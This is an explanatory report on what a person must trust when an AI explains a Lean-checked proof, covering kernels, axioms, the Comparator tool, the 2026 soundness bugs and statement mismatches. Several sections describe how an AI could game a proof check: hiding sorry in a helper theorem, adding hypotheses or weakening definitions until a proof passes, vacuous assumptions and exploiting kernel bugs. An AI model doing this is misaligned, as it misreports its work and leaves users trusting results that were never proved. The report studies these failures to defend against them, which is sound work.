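# What a person still has to trust when an AI explains a machine-checked proof to them

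## What a machine-checked proof is, and the steps from the check to a person's belief

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. The program that does this is called a proof assistant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) that the first ones appeared in the 1960s and 1970s. Those in use today include Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Mathematicians use them to make sure a proof contains no error. Software engineers use them to show that a program meets a written requirement on every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try.

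For decades people wrote machine-checked proofs by hand, slowly, and generally understood what they had proved. AI systems now write them too, sometimes millions of lines at a time, and the person who receives the result usually reads only an AI's plain-language summary. Several steps lie between the computer's check of the proof and that person's belief in the result, and the check covers only one of them.

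### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, which anyone can build on when proving something new in Lean. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code.

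About the smallest theorem one can write in Lean comes from LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, an introduction for programmers:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The theorem's name follows the word `theorem`, the statement being proved follows the colon, and the proof follows `:=`. Here the proof is the single word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which Lean accepts when both sides compute to the same value. The statement and the proof are separate, so Lean would accept `1 + 1 = 3` as a well-formed statement, but an attempt to prove it would fail.

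Most statements use defined terms, such as "prime", "continuous" or "sorted". A definition in Lean gives a name to an object or property, so changing the definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses the name. In this report, "formal statement" therefore means the theorem as written in Lean together with all the definitions it depends on.

A proof relies on earlier theorems, which rely on still earlier ones, down to the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and the third makes related objects equal once a proof has grouped them by the relation. Users can add their own axioms. They can also write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean then records the gap as another axiom. The Lean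 Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If the list includes anything beyond the standard three, the proof is unfinished or rests on an extra assumption.

The part of Lean that decides whether to accept a proof is a comparatively small program, the kernel. To see what it does, take three claims P, Q and R. Suppose we have a proof, `hpq`, that P implies Q, and another, `hqr`, that Q implies R, and we want to show that P implies R. Lean treats a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The proof we want is then

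```
fun hp => hqr (hpq hp)
```

and the kernel checks it from the inside out. It starts with `hp`, which by assumption is a proof of P. Applying `hpq` to it gives a proof of Q, and applying `hqr` to that gives a proof of R. The whole expression therefore turns proofs of P into proofs of R, as the statement requires, and the kernel accepts it.

The check did not depend on what P, Q and R were about. They could be about prime numbers or the brakes of a train. A proof of a million lines is made of steps this small, and each one either follows the rules or does not. Finding the proof may have taken a deep idea, but checking it only means comparing each step with the rules, so a computer can pass a proof that neither it nor any person understands.

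Hardly anyone writes such expressions by hand. People and AI systems use tactics, small programs that search for a proof and pass whatever they find to the kernel. If a faulty tactic produces nonsense, the kernel will reject it. Whether a proof passes doesn't depend on who or what produced it, which is a large part of the appeal of machine checking for work by AI.

### How AI came to write formal proofs in bulk

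Formal proofs were rare until recently because they took so much work to write. The formal version of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took around 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team checked a theorem for the mathematician Peter Scholze, ran from December 2020 to July 2022 (Lee, 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*).

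In autoformalization, an AI does that labour. It reads a paper or textbook and writes the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Hales says this change happened over about twelve months. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with an AI that still needed human help whenever it got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported producing 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, covering large parts of a standard textbook. In March Math Inc. formalized the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, in roughly 500,000 lines before pruning. In May a group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks.

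In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents had written 13 million lines in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a person. Four days later, OpenAI announced that the equations of fluid flow, with an external force, have solutions that blow up in finite time, and released a Lean proof alongside the written one. On 6 October it released 722 mathematical articles, many with Lean code attached. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result. In November, an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the Lean community rushing to recheck it.

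People without a laboratory behind them now use the same tools. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that autoformalizing a paper in February 2026 was far from trivial and produced very poor code. Nine months later, more than a dozen colleagues in his field had formalized their own papers in Lean. Taylor distinguishes autoformalization proper, where the AI works with little human input, from "semi-autoformalization", where a person guides the definitions and statements and the AI does the rest. The difference matters because full autoformalization may produce a theorem whose Lean statement nobody has thought about, whereas in the semi-automatic case at least one person has.

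AI also proves things about software. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of the extra proof checkers now distributed with Lean and then proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision.

### What the person sees

No one is going to read the 13 million lines of Lean in the Fermat proof, so Buzzard compiled it and ran a checking tool over it. He writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that compiling it on a machine with 96 cores took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib. This is a reasonable way to examine a proof of that size, and it worked unusually well here because the theorem is short and famous, and Mathlib already contained a statement of it written by people. The tool could therefore confirm that Claude had proved exactly that statement.

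The proof about fluid flow shows that a machine check can convince mathematicians of a result even when they can't follow most of the written proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but they have little doubt that the result is correct, largely because Lean checked it.

A typical user has less to go on than these experts. The user asks an AI for a result, and the AI sends back a proof that passes the checker, along with a few paragraphs in plain words. The user reads the paragraphs but not the proof or the formal statement. They may not have run the checker either, in which case the claim that the proof passed also comes from the AI. Sometimes one system does every part of the work. In a project on the Riemann zeta function that Anthropic has described, Claude found a new result, offered to write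 it up as a paper, and helped a member of staff produce the Lean version. Two of the company's mathematicians reviewed that work, but an ordinary user would not have their help.

### Splitting a bill

For example, someone might ask an AI for a program that splits a restaurant bill of T cents among n people, where n is at least one, and for a proof that the split is fair.

"Fair" is not a word that Lean knows, so somebody has to write a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. The full specification has three clauses:

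- the program returns exactly n shares, each a whole number of cents;
- the shares sum to T;
- any two shares differ by at most one cent.

For a bill of 100 cents and three people, the correct output is 34, 33 and 33. The three clauses allow no other amounts. If the smallest share is m, then by the third clause every share is either m or m + 1. If k people pay m + 1, the total T is nm + k, and k is less than n because at least one person pays m. So m must be the whole-number part of T divided by n, and k must be the remainder. Dividing 100 by 3 gives 33 with remainder 1, so one person pays 34 and the other two pay 33.

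In Lean, the program, the definition of fairness and the formal statement could look like this:

```
def splitBill (T n : ℕ) : List ℕ :=
  (List.range n).map fun i =>
    if i < T % n then T / n + 1 else T / n

def Fair (T n : ℕ) (s : List ℕ) : Prop :=
  s.length = n ∧ s.sum = T ∧ ∀ a ∈ s, ∀ b ∈ s, a ≤ b + 1

theorem splitBill_fair (T n : ℕ) (hn : n > 0) :
    Fair T n (splitBill T n)
```

The symbol `ℕ` stands for the whole numbers from zero up, `∧` for "and", and `∀ a ∈ s` for "for every a in the list s". The program numbers the people from zero and charges `T % n` of them one extra cent, one person for each cent of the remainder. A proof would follow the last line. The user sees only a message saying, in effect, that the program splits any bill fairly and that Lean has verified it.

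### Five things that have to hold

For that message to justify the belief that the program does what the person wanted, five things have to be true:

1. The check was sound.
2. The formal statement says what the ordinary-language sentence says.
3. The explanation reports the formal statement correctly.
4. The statement is what the person wanted.
5. The formal model fits the world.

Soundness here means that the checker ran on this proof and accepts only what follows from the axioms. A soundness bug is an error in the kernel that lets it accept a proof of something false. Such a bug would make the first step from the check to a person's belief fail.

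The next two requirements are that the Lean statement match the English one and that the AI's summary match the Lean statement. The sentence "any two shares differ by at most one cent" corresponds to the condition in the Lean code that a ≤ b + 1 for every a and b in the list. The two agree because the condition covers each pair in both orders. If they disagreed, there would be a statement mismatch, which the kernel could not detect. When the AI writes "fairly" in its summary, the word may mean the three clauses and nothing more; a summary that claims more than the formal statement is an overclaim. An AI can make either error without the other, so even an accurate summary may describe the wrong theorem.

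Even a correct translation with a faithful summary can fail to capture what the person wanted, which is called the intent gap. As LambdaClass puts it, "Lean verifies what you stated, not what you meant." A model gap is any difference between what the theorem describes and what people use. Here, the theorem is about a mathematical function on whole numbers, while the people at the table are using a compiled program on somebody's phone, with a total that somebody typed in.

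### Buzzard's four questions

Mathematicians have had to work out quickly what a claim of Lean verification is worth. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from November 2026, Buzzard proposed four questions to ask of any collection of Lean code, above all when an AI wrote it. In substance they are:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
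3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The last two questions both lead to tests that a machine can run, though they sound like matters of opinion. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied all four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages, which an AI writes. For the third, it checked which axioms each proof uses, and for the fourth, it ran the files through other, separately written kernels to see whether they agreed. Compiling is also a real test. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a bigger machine.

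Most of Buzzard's list addresses just one of the five requirements. Compiling the code, listing its axioms and running the proof through a second kernel all help establish that the check was sound. Comparing the Lean statement with the informal one addresses statement mismatch. It also catches an overclaim, but only if the informal statement is the sentence the person reads. Often it isn't, because Buzzard has in mind a theorem in a paper, while the user may have only a chat message about the paper.

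The list leaves out what the person wanted and whether the model fits the world. These omissions are mostly reasonable for pure mathematics, because someone who asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wants the Riemann hypothesis, and the hypothesis does not describe a physical system. They are less reasonable for a program that divides up other people's money.

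## What the checker guarantees, and what it takes on trust

When a kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms it depends on, provided the kernel is correct and someone actually ran it on this file. For the restaurant bill, acceptance means that `Fair T n (splitBill T n)` holds for every T and every n above zero, with `Fair` and `splitBill` as the code defines them.

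A single soundness bug in a kernel can make every statement provable. Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof. If a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of `False`, one more step "proves" any other statement, including both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. But the bug doesn't affect proofs that never use the faulty code, and rechecking them with the repaired kernel will confirm that they still pass.

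### Why the kernel is small

N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath project produced one of the first proof checkers in the late 1960s, wanted a checker so simple that a doubter could read it or write another. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after him, if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, part of a university course, notes that one can print such a proof, store it, and check it again later without the program that found it. With such a checker, tactics and any AI that uses them stay outside the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the conclusion to hold but that the proof does not check.

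Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) distinguishes whether the proof file contains a derivation of the formal statement from whether that statement means what its author claims. A machine can check the derivation, and a sceptic who distrusts one checker can use another, but a person has to judge whether the statement has the claimed meaning.

Even a kernel that someone has read line by line depends on the compiler, the program that translated its source code into machine code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserts a back door when it compiles the login program. It also inserts the code that does this into every new version of itself, so the compiler's source code can show no trace of it. Reading a kernel's source therefore cannot rule out a fault in the compiler that built it. A second kernel,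 written in another language and built with another compiler, gives some protection, since the same fault would have to be present in both.

### Axioms and the grades of checking

A proof can be trusted only as far as the axioms it uses. Mathlib relies on Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. An extra axiom could be any statement, including the theorem someone was supposed to prove.

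Suppose the AI that wrote the bill-splitting program could not prove that the shares sum to T. It might leave the gap in a helper theorem:

```
theorem shares_sum (T n : ℕ) (hn : n > 0) :
    (splitBill T n).sum = T := sorry
```

If the proof of `splitBill_fair` then uses `shares_sum`, Lean's editor will still put two blue ticks beside `splitBill_fair`, which usually mean the proof is finished. The ticks would be missing if the gap were in `splitBill_fair` itself, but they don't reflect gaps in the theorems it relies on. Running `#print axioms splitBill_fair`, which lists the axioms the proof depends on, would expose the gap by showing `sorryAx`. The command also exposes proofs that rely on compiled code for a long calculation without checking the answer, because recent versions of Lean record each such answer as an axiom.

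The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks as the risk of deception rises. The next check after the ticks and the list of axioms is a tool called lean4checker, which reads the compiled proofs from disk and runs them through the kernel again. This catches code that has added a theorem to Lean's memory without running it through the kernel. The tool doesn't protect against code that has already tampered with the computer, which is possible because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it.

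Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. They count unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommend always checking them with a stronger tool, Comparator.

A demonstration from September 2026 supports their caution. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue ticks beside it. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text, and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The firm found it while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

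### How Comparator works

Comparator needs two files. The challenge file holds the theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and must come from someone the user trusts. The solution file holds the same statement with a real proof, and can come from anyone. For the restaurant bill, the challenge file would contain the definition of `Fair` and the theorem `splitBill_fair`, with blanks for the program and the proof.

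The tool then works in this order:

1. It compiles each file inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep the file's code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the results as data.
2. It compares the two statements, along with every definition they use.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the user has permitted.
4. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel, and through other kernels if the user asks for them.

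An AI would fail at step 2 if it quietly replaced `Fair` with a condition every list satisfies, or if it changed Lean's notation to make a weak statement look like a strong one.

According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, these guarantees depend on some conditions. The user has to trust everything the challenge file imports, the sandbox has to work, and at least one of the kernels has to be correct. The user also must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because its code could then have altered the challenge file.

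Blanks for definitions need special care. Suppose a challenge is meant to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and it leaves a blank S and requires a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when S does. The intended answer for S is "true" or "false", but a solution can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would pass it, so the documentation requires a further check, perhaps by a person, whenever a solution fills in a definition. The bill-splitting program is also a blank of this kind, but a fairly safe one because the three clauses of `Fair` fix the amounts.

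The meaning of a pass depends on where the challenge file came from. If one AI wrote both files, a pass shows only that they agree. The Fermat proof avoided this problem by using the statement already in Mathlib.

### The bugs of 2026

For many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. Breitner, who works on Lean, says this changed in 2026 because AI models became very good at finding them. People also found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq with Claude's help.

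On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, where more direct attacks were already possible. Comparator was not vulnerable to it.

The next bug got past Comparator. It came to light through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any whole number above zero and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, written in Lean with AI assistance, on 25 July. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old copy of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey had written in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof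 of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how two kernels accepted the same false proof. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the old copy that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the current version of Nanoda no longer had it. The false proof placed an expression that the old copy wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel did not check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

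De Moura concluded that independent checking still worked, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs and one of them was already fixed. A third kernel, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its code for this kind of definition was translated from the official kernel's code and had the same bug.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to examine the kernel. It found more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught. De Moura lists six repairs for these mistakes.

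Selsam later reported three more ways to prove `False`, found with OpenAI's internal models, and Lean's developers closed them in the release of 14 September. Two were in the kernel and one was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a program runs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people checking their own work. But nanoda also accepted the false proof from one of the two kernel bugs, so this time a single mistake was enough to get a false proof past both kernels. That weakens de Moura's argument from early August. Programmers working separately do make the same mistakes. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 programmers independently wrote the same program, and their versions failed together more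 often than chance would predict.

These accounts describe eleven repairs between 22 July and 14 September. As far as they show, none of the bugs would have let an invalid exported proof pass up-to-date copies of all three kernels. Nanoda would have stopped most of them. Nanoda and the official kernel shared one bug, which the developers believe lean4lean never had.

### Are second checkers worth having?

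Two days after Gopinathan's report, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz affair. His *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) compares storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz affair, both the kernel and the second checker failed. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

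Paulson prefers a design that Robin Milner invented in the 1970s, in which the programming language guarantees that only a few trusted functions, one for each rule of logic, can create a theorem. Other code can obtain theorems only by calling those functions, so the system doesn't need to store a proof. Isabelle and HOL Light work this way.

Paulson's deeper complaint is about what Lean puts in its kernel. It has built-in support for elaborate kinds of definition, and the Collatz bug was in that support. Isabelle constructs such definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot make the logic contradictory. The construction is tedious, but it only has to be done once. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness.

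De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, defends the design that Paulson attacks, though it does not mention him. An attacker can bypass most of Lean by writing compiled files directly or by changing the computer's memory, so the kernel must be able to reject a bad proof on its own, in a separate process. Storing the complete proof makes this possible, because one can then check it in another process or with a checker that someone else wrote.

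The summer's bug hunt partly answered Paulson's challenge. Nanoda rejected several false proofs that the official kernel accepted, but people and AI models had already found the bugs, and running nanoda only confirmed that it did not share them. There is a strong case for using a separate checker on proofs from an unknown AI, because the recipient can then check the proof without running any of the AI's code next to the kernel.

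Paulson's point about the size of the kernel still holds, and Lean's developers are acting on something close to it. They have begun to simplify the kernel's logic. Breitner has also written a tool that builds Lean's elaborate definitions from a few basic ones and proves that the results behave as they should, which is much the same tedious work that Paulson recommends.

### Kernels with their own proofs

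Adding more kernels makes a shared bug less likely but can't rule one out. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, had 36 entries by December and ranks them mainly by how few invalid proofs they accept. Tests like these cover only the invalid proofs somebody has thought of, so Lean's developers also wanted a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

On 15 October de Moura announced that Lean 4.35.0 came with four extra kernels: nanoda, lean4lean and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all. Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under Breitner's supervision.

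"Consistent" here means that con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`. The consistency proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

The argument assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians are content to rely on set theory anyway.

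The reasoning is also circular, because the official Lean kernel, whose bugs prompted the effort, checked the proof about con-leche. This is less worrying than it sounds, since a bug in the official kernel would matter only if the consistency proof happened to exploit it, and the bugs found over the summer generally took a deliberately constructed proof to trigger. Anyone still worried can check the same proof with another author's kernel.

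A person still has to trust the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program, as Thompson's lecture suggests. Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, removes much of this need. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for proving things about Rust programs in Lean, to show that it follows the same checking procedure. Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have exactly the same fault as Lean's. If both kernels accept a proof, the remaining sources of error are mostly remote, such as a mistake in Aeneas or faulty hardware.

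Checking is still fast. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

### Who can rerun a check

Nearly anyone could rerun the check on the bill-splitting program. The proof is short enough for an ordinary laptop to handle, and Lean's developers also run a version of Comparator online. But a person would need to know that the tool exists and have a trustworthy challenge file.

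Few people can build the largest proofs themselves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a clean build of the Fermat proof took 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 cores and 512 GiB of memory. That is about 560 core-hours, so a laptop with eight equally fast cores would need about three days, if it had enough memory, which Buzzard's own machine did not.

The company's own checking also shows why "the checker accepted it" needs explanation. Claude's agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which checked each of the 29,511 theorems separately, assuming that the statements each one relied on were true. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on 17 August, nobody had checked the proof as a whole. In principle, every theorem could pass such a check even if two of them relied on each other. Over the next two days the team recompiled every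 theorem outside the platform and then built everything as a single project, which would have failed if the final theorem had relied on anything beyond the three standard axioms. The team later ran Comparator and nanoda on the released files. Nanoda needed small changes to run faster, which Anthropic says did not alter its logical rules.

Those two days of checking came before the September release, so they relied on a kernel that still had some of the bugs Selsam reported. This casts little doubt on the theorem, since only deliberately constructed input triggers the bugs. But anyone who claims a proof is verified should say which versions of which kernels accepted it. Keeping a proof this large up to date is hard. When Anthropic moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repair.

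Proofs are also outgrowing the tools for rechecking them. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and some people propose libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to developments of this size. The largest AI-written proofs may therefore be checked by the fewest independent kernels.

### How much risk is left

If current versions of several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, accept an exported proof, and Comparator has matched its statement to a trusted file, the proof is very unlikely to be invalid. A false theorem would have to exploit faults in every one of those kernels, or a fault in Comparator or its sandbox. Honest mistakes almost never do this, but a deliberate attack might. The Collatz disproof shows that a person working with an AI can combine two bugs in one proof. As of December, however, Breitner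 had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. Whether training could push AI systems towards such behaviour remains an open question, which is a reason to keep the strict checks even for proofs from a source that seems friendly.

In ordinary use, the more likely failure is that nobody ran those checks. The person may have only blue ticks or an AI's word that the proof passed. For a small proof, someone with a trusted challenge file can run the checks in minutes.

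The Lean Language Reference lists what remains uncertain even after the strictest check. Most of the list concerns software, such as the sandbox and the kernels, where better engineering can keep reducing the risk. The list also includes human error in the challenge file, which running another kernel does not address.

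## When the formal statement differs from the sentence it stands for

A statement mismatch, where the Lean statement and the English sentence differ in meaning, can take several forms. The restaurant bill can illustrate most of them.

### How the bill theorem can go wrong

Suppose the AI had written a simpler program for the restaurant bill, one that divides the total by the number of people, drops the remainder and charges everyone the result:

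```
def naiveSplit (T n : ℕ) : List ℕ :=
  List.replicate n (T / n)
```

For 100 cents and three people it returns 33, 33 and 33, which sum to 99. The clause that the shares sum to T is false for this program, so no proof of fairness exists. An AI under pressure to deliver a proof could repair the program. It could also leave the program alone and add a hypothesis to the theorem:

```
theorem naiveSplit_fair (T n : ℕ) (hn : n > 0) (hd : n ∣ T) :
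    Fair T n (naiveSplit T n)
```

The new hypothesis, `n ∣ T`, means that n divides T exactly, so there is no remainder to lose and all three clauses of `Fair` hold. The proof is easy and needs no extra axioms. But the theorem covers only a third of all bills for three people, and a seventh for seven. It doesn't apply to the other bills, where the program leaves the restaurant at least a cent short.

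A conclusion can also be too weak. If `Fair` required only that the shares sum to T, a program could satisfy it by charging one person all 100 cents and the other two nothing. The last line of the theorem would look the same, because the change is inside the definition of `Fair`.

Mathematicians sometimes weaken a conclusion on purpose. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a disproof of Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The package proves that, for every constant C, the number of pairs can exceed n^(1 + C/log log n), which contradicts the conjecture. OpenAI had proved the stronger result that the number can reach n^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ above zero. Either theorem could be described as "a Lean proof that the conjecture is false", and the package's notes state which one it contains. Similarly, OpenAI's December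 papers on four-dimensional spheres claim more than the single counterexample that Lean accepted, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

Changing the order of two phrases can weaken a theorem too. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, give an example from Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture. In his theorem, for every packing there is a constant c such that the density inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, so c may differ from one packing to the next. The intended statement is stronger because there is a single constant c that works for every packing. The weaker version still gives the right density in the limit, because c/r shrinks to zero for each packing.

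A theorem is called vacuous, and is worthless, if its hypotheses can never all hold. If the bill theorem assumed both n > 0 and n < 1, it would be true of any program, because no whole number satisfies both conditions and so no bill could be a counterexample. Such a contradiction can be hard to notice in a Lean file, where variables and assumptions may be declared far above the theorem that uses them. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Rute (2025) listed "some inconsistent variables put before the theorem" among the ways an AI could make a bad proof look believable, though he said such tricks had been rare so far.

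*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56*, a paper from October 2026 with AI-written Lean code, treats vacuity as the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out. It also reports two faulty statements from its own project. One accurately translated a published claim that was wrong, and the other did not match the publication it came from. A hypothesis can also contain the desired conclusion in disguise, a risk that *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) mentions for large bundles of assumptions.

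Other mismatches come from Lean's conventions. Its whole numbers stop at zero, so 100 − 150 is 0. If the specification expressed "the shares sum to the total" as `T - s.sum = 0`, shares of 50, 50 and 50 would satisfy it, although three people would then pay 150 cents for a 100-cent meal. Lean also defines any number divided by zero as zero, so that people don't have to prove a divisor is nonzero whenever they write a fraction. This makes x = 0 a solution of 1/x = 0 in Lean, although the equation has no solution on paper.

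A convention can also make a definition mean something other than its name suggests. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of research problems that Google DeepMind maintains in Lean. One of the collection's early definitions, for polynomials with odd coefficients, required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But Lean gives each polynomial a coefficient for every power, and those above the polynomial's degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem that assumed odd coefficients would have been vacuous.

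### Why false statements get noticed and weak ones get proved

In his post on Xena, Buzzard gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts the formal statement as well-formed, but the statement is false because `ℕ` includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck, look for the reason and soon find the zero case.

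A formal statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended one, so the work goes smoothly and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement. An AI that fails to prove the right statement, and is free to edit it, can keep adding hypotheses or weakening the conclusion until a proof goes through. As a result, when a proved theorem differs from its English version, it tends to be weaker.

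The danger is reversed for disproofs, because a statement that is too strong is easy to refute. An AI asked to settle Fermat's Last Theorem from Buzzard's line could truthfully report a verified counterexample in which every number except n is zero.

Google DeepMind's experience supports this argument. *Formal Conjectures* reports that automated provers regularly attempt to prove and disprove the statements in its collection, and that when people inspect the successes, they mostly find errors in the statements. This can happen even when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of open problems have a faulty formal version that is trivial to prove, and a prover can solve 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 problems, it would prove 20 faulty statements and about 10 correct ones, so two thirds of its successes would not solve the intended problem. If it could solve half of the correct problems, the faulty ones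 would make up only about 4% of its successes.

The assumption of 2 in 100 is in line with an audit of 100 statements from the collection, most of which were theorems with known proofs or simple checks on definitions. The audit found 14 that did not match their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. At most two of those three had a trivial shortcut.

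### What reviewers have found in collections of formal statements

*Formal Conjectures* has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems. Its maintainers have fixed 291 mismatches and sorted them by where the error arose. In a translation error, the English problem was accurate and explicit, but the Lean version did not match it. An underspecified problem was accurate but relied on something unstated. In a source error, the English text was not what its author intended. The examples below are Erdős problems.

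| Where the error arose | Type of error | Cases fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntax | 9 | Problem 1054: a misplaced bracket turned a question about whether a ratio grows without limit into one about whether the ratio itself equals infinity |
| Translation | Unexpected behaviour of a Lean type or operation | 103 | Problem 274: Lean's notion of a partition required the pieces to generate a group, but the problem requires them to cover it |
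| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a wrong quantifier | 140 | Problem 944: the Lean version fixed the graph's set of points in advance, but the problem allows any graph |
| Underspecified | Unstated convention | 23 | Problem 128: "subgraph" had to mean a subgraph that keeps every edge between its points |
| Source | Wording that changed as people repeated it | 15 | Problem 918: one paper has "at most ℵ₀" where another has "ℵ₀" |
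| Source | Mathematical mistake | 1 | Problem 728: the text left out an upper bound, which made the question trivial |

Translation errors account for 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. A person who reads Lean and has the English problem at hand can find these. Source errors are harder to find, because the Lean version may match the English sentence perfectly. They may also be more common than the table suggests, since it counts only the errors that somebody noticed.

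Formalizing a problem can also improve its English statement. Erdős problem 978 was to determine whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. After several attempts to write this in Lean, the published problem gained three conditions: k must be greater than 3, k must not be a power of two, and no prime's (k − 2)th power may divide every value of f.

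Mismatches were more common in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that researchers have long used to test AI provers. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and informal statements disagreed for more than half the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems had been impossible to prove, for instance because of a missing bracket. Many others were easier than the competition problem. Some covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers, and some gave the prover the answer that contestants had to find.

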